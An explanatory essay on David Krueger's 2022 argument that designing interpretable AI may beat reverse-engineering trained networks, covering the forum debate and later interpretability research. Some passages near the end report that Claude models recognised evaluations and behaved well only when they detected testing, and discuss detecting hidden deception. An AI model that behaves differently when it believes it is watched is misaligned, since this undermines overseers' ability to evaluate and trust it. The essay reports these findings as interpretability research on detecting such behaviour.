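# David Krueger's "Cars and Elephants" argument against mechanistic interpretability

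## What the post argues

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Many artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have put hope in this work. In *Cars and Elephants* (2022), a two-minute post on the forum LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger argued that this hope may be misplaced. He wrote that if powerful AI systems can be both competitive and understandable, designing them that way looks more promising than training opaque systems and trying to understand them afterwards. He argued largely through an analogy with a broken-down car and a healthy elephant.

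### Trained networks and the attempt to read them

A neural network is a long calculation done in steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest design, a layer computes f(Wx + b), which means it multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W, adds a list b, and applies a fixed function f, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a set of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The numbers in every layer's W and b are the network's parameters, and large models have many billions of them.

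Engineers write the formula, but training sets the parameters, which start at random values. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each a little in the better direction. After very many such steps, the network performs well. What it has learned is stored in the parameter values, without the variable names, comments or design documents that a programmer would leave. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Krueger has since made the same point about an AI's goals in a newsletter essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He argues that developers do not program the goals, and that training by trial and error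 is closer to teaching a dog tricks with treats, which makes it hard to know what the AI's goals are.

Mechanistic interpretability works backwards from a model's finished parameters. In a note from the same year as Krueger's post, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compared this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program without its source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps that would also work for an engine or a piece of software: taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

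When this succeeds, the result is often a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable behaviour. One well-known circuit in language models detects an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Krueger" has come after "David" once, the circuit makes "Krueger" more likely the next time "David" appears.

Mechanistic interpretability interests safety researchers because tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that testers think to try, and a system might behave well just because someone is testing it. In the discussion under the post, Krueger summed up the usual motivation as finding out whether a model is doing something bad, such as deceiving people, and then withholding the model, no longer building systems that way, or training against the deception.

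### Krueger in 2022 and since

Krueger was at Cambridge when he wrote the post. The University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI* (2023) describes him as an assistant professor with a research group on deep learning, AI alignment and AI safety. *David Krueger*, a profile from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists interpretability among his research areas. But in the post he called himself, as far as he could tell, "the biggest interpretability hater/skeptic" he had met in AI existential safety, the community that works to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster.

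He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of the Quebec AI institute Mila, according to Mila's *Portrait of David Scott Krueger*. He also heads Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence, and he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Krueger, 2026).

Krueger's later remarks on interpretability are brief. In his April and June 2026 interviews with Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he listed interpretability, alignment and safety testing as big unsolved research problems. He said they could take decades and could prove "effectively unsolvable for the kind of systems that we currently develop". The restriction to current systems fits his 2022 argument, which leaves room for other kinds of systems, but he was speaking of all three problems together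 and did not return to the comparison with designed systems.

### Weak and strong tractability

The post opens with two definitions. Both concern AGI-level systems, meaning AI systems with general abilities at about human level or above.

Weak tractability is the thesis that "AGI-level systems are interpretable in principle", by which Krueger means that, with suitable tools and instructions, "humans have the capacity to fully understand their workings in practice". The thesis would be false if intelligence involved irreducible complexity, for example because it depends on concepts that have no sharp boundaries and cannot be broken down into simpler ones. Krueger suggests that some aspects of perception, and abstract concepts such as fairness, may be like this.

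Strong tractability is the thesis that "We can build interpretable AGI-level systems without sacrificing too much competitiveness." Competitiveness is how close a safer or more interpretable system comes to the performance and cost of the best alternative. It matters because a developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to want an interpretable system that performs poorly.

Weak and strong tractability differ partly in scope. Weak tractability is a claim about AGI-level systems in general, while strong tractability requires only that people can build some AGI-level system that is interpretable and good enough to compete. Strong tractability could therefore be true even if every network trained by today's methods stays opaque, as long as somebody could design an interpretable one instead.

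### The car and the elephant

Krueger imagines that we have a broken-down car with some bad parts and want a car that is safe to drive. We could repair it and replace the bad parts. We also have an elephant in perfect working order, so we could instead tinker with it, trying to learn how it works and make its behaviour safer and more predictable.

Working on the elephant stands for mechanistic interpretability. The elephant is the trained network. It already does impressive things, but nobody designed its inner workings. The car does not run at present, but a mechanic knows what each part is for. Repairing it stands for something like the programme of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Krueger describes as a neurosymbolic approach (combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules) based on modularity, probabilistic programming and formal methods. Probabilistic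 programming means writing models as programs with random variables, from which the computer infers what is likely given the data. Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

Krueger compares starting from a design that people understand but that performs badly with starting from a working system that they do not understand. Because elephants evolved, the analogy could also suggest a contrast between evolved and engineered minds, but Krueger does not draw one.

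The choice of an elephant biases the comparison toward the car. Someone who wants to drive somewhere has little use for an elephant, however tame, whereas a trained network already does much of what its users want. A commenter, LawrenceC, made this objection in the thread, saying that much of the reason not to choose the elephant is that elephants are a poor solution to the problem. The analogy shows what kind of choice Krueger has in mind, but the reasons for choosing either option have to come from his accompanying argument.

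### The premises

That argument fills a single paragraph of the post. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. If strong tractability is true, simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, and people can recognise them.
2. If there are no such principles, mechanistic interpretability will not yield safe, competitive systems either.
3. Older AI research has already produced candidates for some of these principles.
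4. Nothing shows that it is easier to recognise and extract the principles from neural networks than to build them into a system deliberately.

Krueger concludes that if strong tractability holds, mechanistic interpretability is "likely not the best way" to build competitive AGI-level systems. This claim compares two ways of building such systems, so interpretability could still be the second-best way, or be useful for other purposes.

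Premise 2 is not strictly necessary for a conclusion that already assumes strong tractability, but it addresses a possible objection. An interpretability researcher might say that intelligence has no simple principles, so engineers cannot design it in. Krueger answers that there would then be nothing simple to find inside a network either. On this argument, interpretability could succeed only where engineering could too. Krueger himself leans towards the view that neither can succeed, and he suspects in a footnote that even weak tractability is false.

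The older research in premise 3 is what Krueger calls GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), meaning programs that reason with explicit symbols, logical rules and search. He does not list the principles he has in mind. In the thread he gives modularity as an example of a property that neurosymbolic methods can enforce or encourage.

Krueger phrased premise 4 as a question, asking why anyone would expect extraction to be easier than building. This puts the burden of proof on defenders of interpretability. For a reader who sees no reason to place it there, the premise doesn't show that either task is easier, since a lack of evidence that extraction is easier is not evidence that building is. Krueger therefore needs premise 3, the claim that engineers already have a head start, and the argument's strength depends heavily on how good the candidates from older AI research are.

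The definition of strong tractability is also ambiguous, because it is a claim about what we can "build". If building means assembling a system from parts that its makers understand, then accepting strong tractability already means accepting that the engineering route leads to a competitive system, which is most of the conclusion. If building also includes training a network and then successfully interpreting it, the definition is neutral, but it gives no reason to think that people could have designed the system themselves.

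Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised a closely related point in the thread by asking what "interpretable" means. If it means understanding a system clearly enough to build it from scratch, Nanda found the argument "somewhat plausible" but thought it unlikely that we live in such a world. Under Nanda's own, less demanding definition of strong tractability, AGI-level systems would consist of interpretable pieces that correspond to understandable concepts, and researchers could trace any behaviour to a combination of those pieces. People might still be unable to define the pieces and work out how to put them together. Krueger agreed that interpretability comes in degrees, and replied that one can approach any given degree from either side, by extracting the pieces or by assembling them.

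The definition does not make the argument wholly circular. People might be able to build an interpretable system without that being the easier or faster route, so the argument still needs the comparison in premise 4. But because the definition uses the word "build", the starting assumption may already contain much of the engineering case, and a believer in interpretability could easily accept it without noticing.

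Nanda's reply also points to a case that premises 1 and 2 leave out. Krueger considers a world with simple principles that people can recognise and a world without any. In an intermediate world, the principles exist and people would recognise them if they saw them, but would not have thought of them unaided. The ideas from older AI research might then be the wrong ones, and people might learn the right ones by studying trained networks.

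Something like this has happened on a small scale. Sharkey and colleagues cite a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and to add them by combining the rotations. Researchers understood the method only afterwards. The example is modest, since mathematicians have long known that rotations add in this way, and a programmer can write modular addition in one line. It shows that training can arrive at an intelligible method that nobody specified, but it is little guide to how often the principles behind general intelligence would be of that kind.

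### How much Krueger claimed

Krueger qualified the argument heavily. The post's full title includes the word "handwavy". He had thought of the argument a few days earlier, spent about an hour writing it up, and published it because he felt he too rarely shared his opinions publicly. He did not try to anticipate counter-arguments, such as the objection that the designed methods "aren't actually more interpretable".

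Krueger also allowed that interpretability could help with safety in many ways. He thought it made sense as part of a portfolio of approaches, as an extra "danger detector" that might catch some real problems even if it missed many others, or as one of several imperfect safeguards used together. The post ends with a bonus reason for scepticism, separate from the main argument, which is that a deployed system will draw on resources outside itself, much as people write things down to aid their memory.

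Krueger found it bizarre that nearly the whole existential safety community seemed to him very excited about interpretability and "entirely dismissive" of Russell. He did not argue that Russell's approach was clearly superior. Koen Holtman, who also works on existential risk from AI, replied that he was not very excited about interpretability either. He suspected a filter bubble, with enthusiasts posting on the forum more than others.

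Another commenter, Aaron Scher, summarised the post as holding that, if interpretability is highly tractable, it "will be better" to build interpretable systems from the ground up than to adjust unsafe ones. Krueger corrected this to the weaker claim that "it may be better, and people should seriously consider this", not "it is better". Read this way, the post argues for moving some effort towards engineering, and to refute it, an opponent has to show that the engineering route does not deserve serious consideration.

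### Engineering and reverse engineering

Within days Krueger published a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), suggesting that the distinction he had tried to draw with the car and the elephant might be between engineering and reverse engineering. He classed mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. He classed "well-founded AI" as engineering, using Russell's term for AI built so that we can rigorously understand how it works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do.

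Krueger compared two approaches to building AI, in what he called a gross simplification. Deep learning gives us advanced systems that we do not understand well, and better reverse engineering would improve our understanding of them. Well-founded AI gives us systems that we understand well but that are less advanced, and better engineering would improve their abilities. Both approaches aim at a system that is advanced and well understood. Reverse engineering is better for competitiveness because it starts with the more advanced system, while engineering is better for safety because it starts with the one people understand. Krueger added that researchers can pursue both approaches and look for ways to combine them.

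The follow-up takes a milder position than the first post. In the original analogy, a tamed elephant never becomes a car, but in the follow-up both approaches lead to the same kind of system, and the question is which is easier. Krueger no longer gave an answer, saying he was unsure which end was the easier place to start. His intuition was that researchers would face the same underlying difficulty either way, although he mentioned that an argument in the style of P versus NP, the question of whether solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find, might favour reverse engineering.

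He expected people to object that we do not really understand well-founded engineered systems any better than neural networks. In a footnote, he wrote that he did not feel equipped to judge that claim "beyond extremely simple cases".

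## Whether a designed alternative to deep learning exists

The analogy requires a car, meaning a design that people understand and could get running with enough work. Krueger did not describe such a design but pointed to Stuart Russell's research. His claim that older AI research gives engineers a head start therefore depends on what Russell's programme contains and how far it has progressed.

### Russell's programme

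Russell's stated goal is to show that well-founded AI can be both powerful and safe. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview with Schmidt Sciences, which awarded him a fellowship for this work, he said he wants to draw effort away from the big technology firms' "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems". His core hypothesis is that a general-purpose system has to know things and reason with that knowledge. The fellowship's project page, *Stuart Russell*, illustrates this with the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. An AI system that invented such an instrument would need to know physics, because it could not have learned the design from billions of earlier observatories.

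The project combines probabilistic programming, a theory of how to build agents from components, and formal proofs that the software is correct. The probabilistic programs store knowledge in variables with defined meanings. The theory is meant to let engineers predict how an agent will behave from the known properties of its components and how they fit together. In his lecture slides *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) added a secure digital ecosystem, in which software carries proofs of safety and hardware runs only certified software.

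Stuart Russell told the US Senate in December 2023 that AI research worked much like this for most of its history. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* compares the older method to aeronautics. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, described each part mathematically and combined them, and they could usually predict whether a design change would improve performance.

The designed alternative Russell describes would still be partly learned. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he predicted that over the coming decade the field would swing back towards modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw sensory data. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example, and stressed that engineers need not write the modular representations by hand, because a system can learn them from data.

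### What a small probabilistic model makes visible

*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) illustrates probabilistic programming with a program that rolls three dice. A user can fix the total at 13 and ask how likely it is that the second die is even. There are 21 equally likely ways to roll 13, and the second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability is 4/7. The user writes only the dice-rolling program and the question, and a general inference procedure computes the answer.

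A slightly larger model, which Alpaydın (2010), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, uses for teaching, concerns wet grass. The probability of rain is 0.4, and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.2, whether or not it rains. The probability of wet grass depends on both:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.95 |
| Yes | Off | 0.90 |
| No | On | 0.90 |
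| No | Off | 0.10 |

Weighting each row by how often it occurs gives an overall probability of wet grass of 0.076 + 0.288 + 0.108 + 0.048 = 0.52. The sprinkler is on in the first and third rows, which contribute 0.184. If someone sees that the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler is on therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.184/0.52, or about 0.35. If they then learn that it rained, the probability falls to 0.21, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass.

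A reader can check every step of this reasoning and see what the model leaves out. The model treats rain and the sprinkler as independent, which is wrong if the owner turns the sprinkler off in wet weather. An engineer could correct that by making the sprinkler's probability depend on rain, without changing the table for wet grass. A neural network trained on the same observations might predict just as well, but nobody could find the assumption about rain and sprinklers by looking at a particular parameter.

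### What the programme has produced

The best example of a working system is NET-VISA, which Russell and colleagues built to help monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It uses signals from seismic stations around the world to infer which earthquakes and explosions have occurred, even though about 90% of the detections are false alarms. The model explicitly represents the geophysics, including where events tend to happen, how seismic waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that, of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 from 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% and NET-VISA missed 11.1%. In his 2022 essay, Russell described NET-VISA as the treaty's new monitoring system and said the original model had taken only a few minutes to write.

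NET-VISA shows that a readable design can beat an established system on a difficult real task. But seismologists already knew the relevant physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of conversation or of writing software. In 2015 Russell also named inference and learning as the method's major bottlenecks. General-purpose inference was too slow for most real applications, and researchers knew little about how to feasibly learn a model's structure, as opposed to its numerical parameters. A letter in Communications of the ACM disputed both points, saying that the neighbouring field of statistical relational learning had developed many efficient algorithms for inference and for learning structure. Even if the letter was right, such algorithms fall far short of a general-purpose system.

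The fellowship has so far produced theory and tools. Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from 2023 and 2024. Four cover inference for probabilistic programs, the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), coordination between agents, and the automatic writing of programs. The fifth, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner, Russell and others, investigates whether a trained network has learned to consider future moves. Russell's own group has therefore done interpretability research as well as work on designed alternatives.

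More recent work also combines probabilistic programs with neural networks. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), a language model guides the search for a probabilistic program that describes an environment an agent can only partly observe. The resulting program may be readable, but an opaque network helped to find it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes probabilistic programs as a language for automated science, in which a system could express a hypothesis as a program, infer hidden quantities from noisy data and choose the most informative next experiment. The proposed system would also use neural networks and laboratory automation, but the paper describes what such a system could do more than what any has done.

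As of 2026, Russell's approach has produced good components and some successful specialised systems, but no designed general-purpose system. Candidate principles exist, which is all Krueger's premise requires, but his analogy to a car that needs some repairs requires a good deal more.

### Wentworth's objection about labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the candidate alternatives to deep learning were as readable as they look. He had argued this earlier in 2022 in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, and he raised the argument again in the comments on Krueger's post.

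His example is a network of five variables in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the network look easy to understand, but the calculations do not depend on them. The same network could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Replacing all the labels with random strings would remove most of the apparent meaning without changing the mathematics.

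Wentworth holds that interpretability is the task of connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. In a neural network, a researcher might look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In a probabilistic model, the equivalent task is to ignore a variable's label and find out what the variable actually corresponds to. Labeling the variable "tree" does not help with this, and may do harm because people may think they have already finished.

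The argument proves less than its title suggests. Without the labels, a reader of the five-variable network could still see which variables influence which and predict that evidence for one cause of a wet sidewalk would lower the probability of the other. And if an engineer connects the variable "sprinkler" to a sensor on the valve, that connection gives the label its meaning for as long as the sensor works. The objection is stronger when a system learns its variables from data, as Russell allows, because nobody has decided in advance what each one stands for.

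In the thread, Wentworth turned this into a new version of the analogy. He wrote that we have a Flintstones car rather than a broken car. The cartoon's car looks like a car only while the legs of the people running underneath are hidden. The legs presumably stand for the human understanding that labels bring to a symbolic model from outside. In his version, we lack the mechanics, thermodynamics and chemistry needed to build an engine, and we study the elephant mainly to learn them.

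### The exchange over symbol grounding

Krueger replied that if we lack the basic principles, mechanistic interpretability becomes much harder too, since we would have to use its tools to discover those principles. He added that people usually justified the research as a way to catch models behaving badly, not for this purpose. The first point is fair, but it does little to support designing an alternative to deep learning, because if both approaches require principles that nobody has, engineers lose the advantage they were supposed to have.

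He then argued that Wentworth's objection was largely irrelevant because it concerned symbol grounding, the problem of making an internal symbol correspond reliably to what it is meant to represent. Much interpretability research instead studies how a model uses its concepts within a larger algorithm, and neurosymbolic methods can help there by enforcing properties such as modularity.

Wentworth partly accepted this, but thought modularity was of limited use without grounding. For example, one module might recognise objects and pass symbols to another that makes plans. If nobody knows what the symbols reliably mean, an engineer can follow the planner's logic and still not know what it is planning about. Training a network to output the word "pedestrian" does not guarantee that the output reliably means a pedestrian is present, because a network can do well in training while tracking something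 slightly different. Wentworth liked the idea of using neural networks for grounding and building readable logic on top, but he said this would require interpretability.

Krueger objected to calling interpretability "necessary". He thought the claim was false if "interpretability" meant mechanistic interpretability as people currently practise it, and a tautology if it simply meant having well-grounded symbols. Justified confidence in the grounding might instead come from a principled understanding of how to train systems that ground their symbols as intended, from empirical work, or from a combination of these with mechanistic interpretability. He was not sure that any of this would provide enough confidence, which he considered a good argument for pursuing governance.

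NET-VISA gives some support to the empirical option. Its users can check whether the events it infers are real by comparing them with records from dense regional seismic networks, without a theory of the software's internals. Such a check requires a second, better source of information about the same events, and it is much less clear what that source would be for a variable meant to represent fairness or a person's intentions. Krueger showed that interpretability is not the only conceivable way to ground symbols, but he did not have another method ready to use.

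### Size and ability

A commenter who otherwise agreed with Wentworth objected to his title. The commenter compared a probabilistic program that needs M unlabelled parameters for a task with a neural network that needs N, where M is much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some technical sense, but people can understand neither. The commenter expected probabilistic programs to grow to billions of unlabelled nodes and connections before they reached AGI level, and suggested that a better title would say such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

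This matters for Krueger's argument because the readable examples are all small or specialised. The wet-grass model has six numbers. NET-VISA can create hundreds of thousands of random variables while it runs, but it generates them from a short description with a few repeated patterns. General knowledge may not compress as well, so a designer who insists on a short description may have to give up some of the system's abilities.

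In 2022, Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) commented under Krueger's post that nobody had any idea how to build a car that could do many of the things GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do. But he allowed that these abilities might not be irreducibly complex. The space of possible programs might just be easier to search when the programs take the form of large neural networks, in which case a clean solution could exist that nobody had thought of.

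The gap has since widened. Systems built on language models now carry out long tasks by reasoning in ordinary language and operating other software, and no system designed without a trained network at its centre comes close. Russell's predicted swing back to modular design has several years left to come true, but the core of the leading general-purpose systems has not moved in that direction. He told the Senate in 2023 that large language models were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", though he said nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or what else the puzzle needed.

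### Building cleanly and debugging afterwards

Koen Holtman defended the design approach by comparing neural networks with badly written software. He wrote that a deep network resembles a program by an amateur who knows nothing about the subject and has carefully adjusted the code until it passes every test. It may be very hard to interpret, and it may fail spectacularly on inputs that the tests did not include. According to Holtman, engineers who work on provable safety long ago gave up trying to prove such spaghetti code safe, and instead build programs from the ground up to be safe and readable.

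The comparison explains why a safety engineer would prefer the car. But a software engineer who throws away bad code usually knows what the program should do and how to write a better one, while nobody can supply a specification or a replacement for most of what language models do. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes the programming model of today's AI agents as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified". It proposes adapting established methods from programming-language research to specify what agents should do, check them before they run and monitor them while they run. This brings some of Holtman's discipline to systems that still contain a trained network.

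Clean design also does not remove the need to investigate a finished system. A commenter on Krueger's follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, noted that a large codebase can be well commented and labeled throughout and still contain bugs and interactions that its engineers never intended. Before deploying a powerful well-founded system, people would probably still need general reverse-engineering skill to explain how the whole process works in various test cases.

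Krueger did not accept this. He found the idea of a general reverse-engineering skill vague, though he agreed that any system needs testing before deployment. He thought the main obstacle with something so complex is people's ability to comprehend a full explanation, however they arrive at it. This also weakens his own position, because the follow-up had described well-founded systems as well understood from the start, and a large enough one would not be. But he saw no reason to think that reverse engineering would overcome the obstacle more easily, and if the obstacle was not real, he asked, "why can't we just do it via engineering?"

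## How much of a model has to be understood

People may not be able to understand a full explanation of a powerful AI system, but safety may not require one. Ryan Greenblatt, who was working on practical uses of models' internals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this objection in the thread. He broadly agreed with Krueger's post but thought its argument applied only to the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability.

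### Getting a signal without the whole explanation

Greenblatt suggested replacing "mechanistic interpretability" in the post with "comprehensive reverse engineering" or "microscope AI". Microscope AI means learning from a model by reading its internals instead of letting it act. A chemist might, for example, train a network to predict reactions and then study its parameters to find out what it has learned about chemistry. Greenblatt accepted that microscope AI is very useful only if people can understand more or less everything the model does. Detecting lies requires less understanding, because a researcher can get some signal about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word.

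Krueger replied that people constantly say "mechanistic interpretability" and almost never use the more specific terms, so the objection felt to him like moving the goalposts. He had a point about usage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the "ambition for comprehensive reverse engineering" among the field's distinguishing features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team historically focused primarily on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully.

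Krueger called Greenblatt's claim "almost trivially true" and said they probably disagreed about how much signal a partial understanding gives. He thought people probably do need to know how a model predicts "is" or "was" to determine whether it is lying. He did not say why, but changing only the tense can turn a true statement into a lie. If a bridge has cracked since its last inspection, "the bridge was safe" is true but "the bridge is safe" is false. In the comments on *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, he added that the safety properties people want from the research would require explaining how the entire process works.

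A case from 2025 favours Greenblatt. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published that December, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept inside the model. They then subtracted it from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. This reduced the model's awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

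The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, but they still found a problem that ordinary tests had missed. The method only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher than 8%, and the result sets no upper limit on how badly the model might behave. The DeepMind researchers also warn that it is hard to verify that such a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

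### Guarantees and the unexplained remainder

Lawrence Chan hoped for such a limit. He agreed with Krueger that there was a good chance both forms of the tractability claim were false, and doubted that any explanation of a powerful language model could be faithful, complete and understandable to humans. He thought the main reasons to do the research were that "we can bound the behavior of the AI" or help weaker AIs understand a powerful one.

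Scott Emmons, another commenter, took "bound" to mean a worst-case guarantee. He asked how anyone could know that the part of the AI they did not understand wouldn't ruin it. Nobody in the thread answered him.

It is at least logically possible to prove a bound on a model's behavior without fully understanding the model. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero. Researchers understand the components that contribute +5 to the score, and can prove that everything else contributes at least −2. The score is then at least 3, so the model refuses, although nobody can explain the rest of the calculation. If the rest could contribute −6, there would be no guarantee, however well the researchers understood the components they had studied. They need to prove a limit on what the unexplained part can contribute, for every input they care about.

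For large models, the unexplained remainder is a serious problem. Many researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. Google DeepMind's researchers report that the reconstructions differ significantly from the original activations, and that this error shows no signs of going away. It is also hard to measure what one component of a network contributes, because other components may compensate when an experimenter disables it.

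The podcast host Robert Wiblin put much the same worry to Nanda in July 2025, asking whether deception could be hidden in the 10% or even the 1% of a model that nobody understands. Nanda, who by then ran DeepMind's interpretability team, said that no field of safety should be expected to provide enough confidence to rule this out, and that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful. He favours layering several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. This is close to Krueger's 2022 concession that interpretability could be one of several stacked safeguards.

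Emmons also objected to Chan's second aim. He wrote that if weaker AIs understand a powerful AI and humans don't, the system is still uninterpretable to humans, and this is a form of amplification, which means using AI helpers to extend what people can supervise. Nanda thought this was partly semantics. He didn't care whether people understood the system directly or through weaker AIs, as long as they understood it well enough to make aligned systems.

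Anthropic researchers have since built something like this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model classified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

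A person can read these descriptions directly, which partly answers Emmons's objection. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. The helpers also began as copies of the model, so the experiment does not show that a much weaker AI could explain a stronger one.

### Concepts without a crisp core

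Krueger wrote that his suspicion that weak tractability is false may account for more of his scepticism than the argument about cars and elephants. The issue is whether every concept has a "crisp" core.

A triangle has a precise definition, which a program can capture by checking for three straight sides. Fairness, Krueger's example, is harder to define, because people call a tax, a referee's decision and the division of a cake fair for different reasons and disagree about many cases. A network might judge fairness by adding up thousands of small tendencies, none of which means much alone. A complete list of these tendencies would be accurate, but it might not help a reader understand fairness or the network any better.

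A commenter, Noosphere89, objected that claims about what is possible "in principle" are trivially true, and that what matters is what people can do with a given set of resources. The objection doesn't quite fit Krueger's definition, which requires that humans have the capacity to understand the system in practice. If some of the concepts needed for general intelligence are like fairness as he describes it, no tool will give people that capacity, and designers won't be able to write those concepts down either.

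Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defended a similar view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. They see no more reason to explain a model neuron by neuron than meteorologists have to forecast the weather by following every molecule. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so they also think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

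Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict, since nobody could understand an airliner from a paragraph either. Much of a model's size may also come from stored facts, which a person need not memorise to understand how the model works, just as with the books in a library. The point about exceptions is harder to answer, because a short explanation leaves out rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

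Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with a history of disappointing methods. In a 2023 study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Those components performed less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so the explanation had been only partial. This record is a reason to expect less from current methods, but it is little evidence of whether an explanation exists for better methods to find. Christopher Potts (2025) is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

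### Readable neurons and unreadable totals

The best recent evidence for weak tractability comes from individual neurons, the units inside a network's layers. Researchers had largely stopped studying them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The features that sparse autoencoders found were meant to have clearer meanings, but some turned out to be vague too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

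In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

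Cammarata's explanation of the messier neurons bears on Krueger's doubt. He thinks neurons grow offshoots during training, as a branch does. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Concepts like these have blurred edges, but a person can make sense of them. Fairness may still be harder to understand, because it may have no central example like the Titanic. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

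Jasmine Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts that look unrelated, some about John the evangelist and others about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact across many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

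Both results make weak tractability more plausible than it looked in 2022, because they suggest that most of the parts are readable. But a person must still understand the parts in combination. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to predict each token (a word or word fragment) almost as well as it does with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to go through the neurons for a single token.

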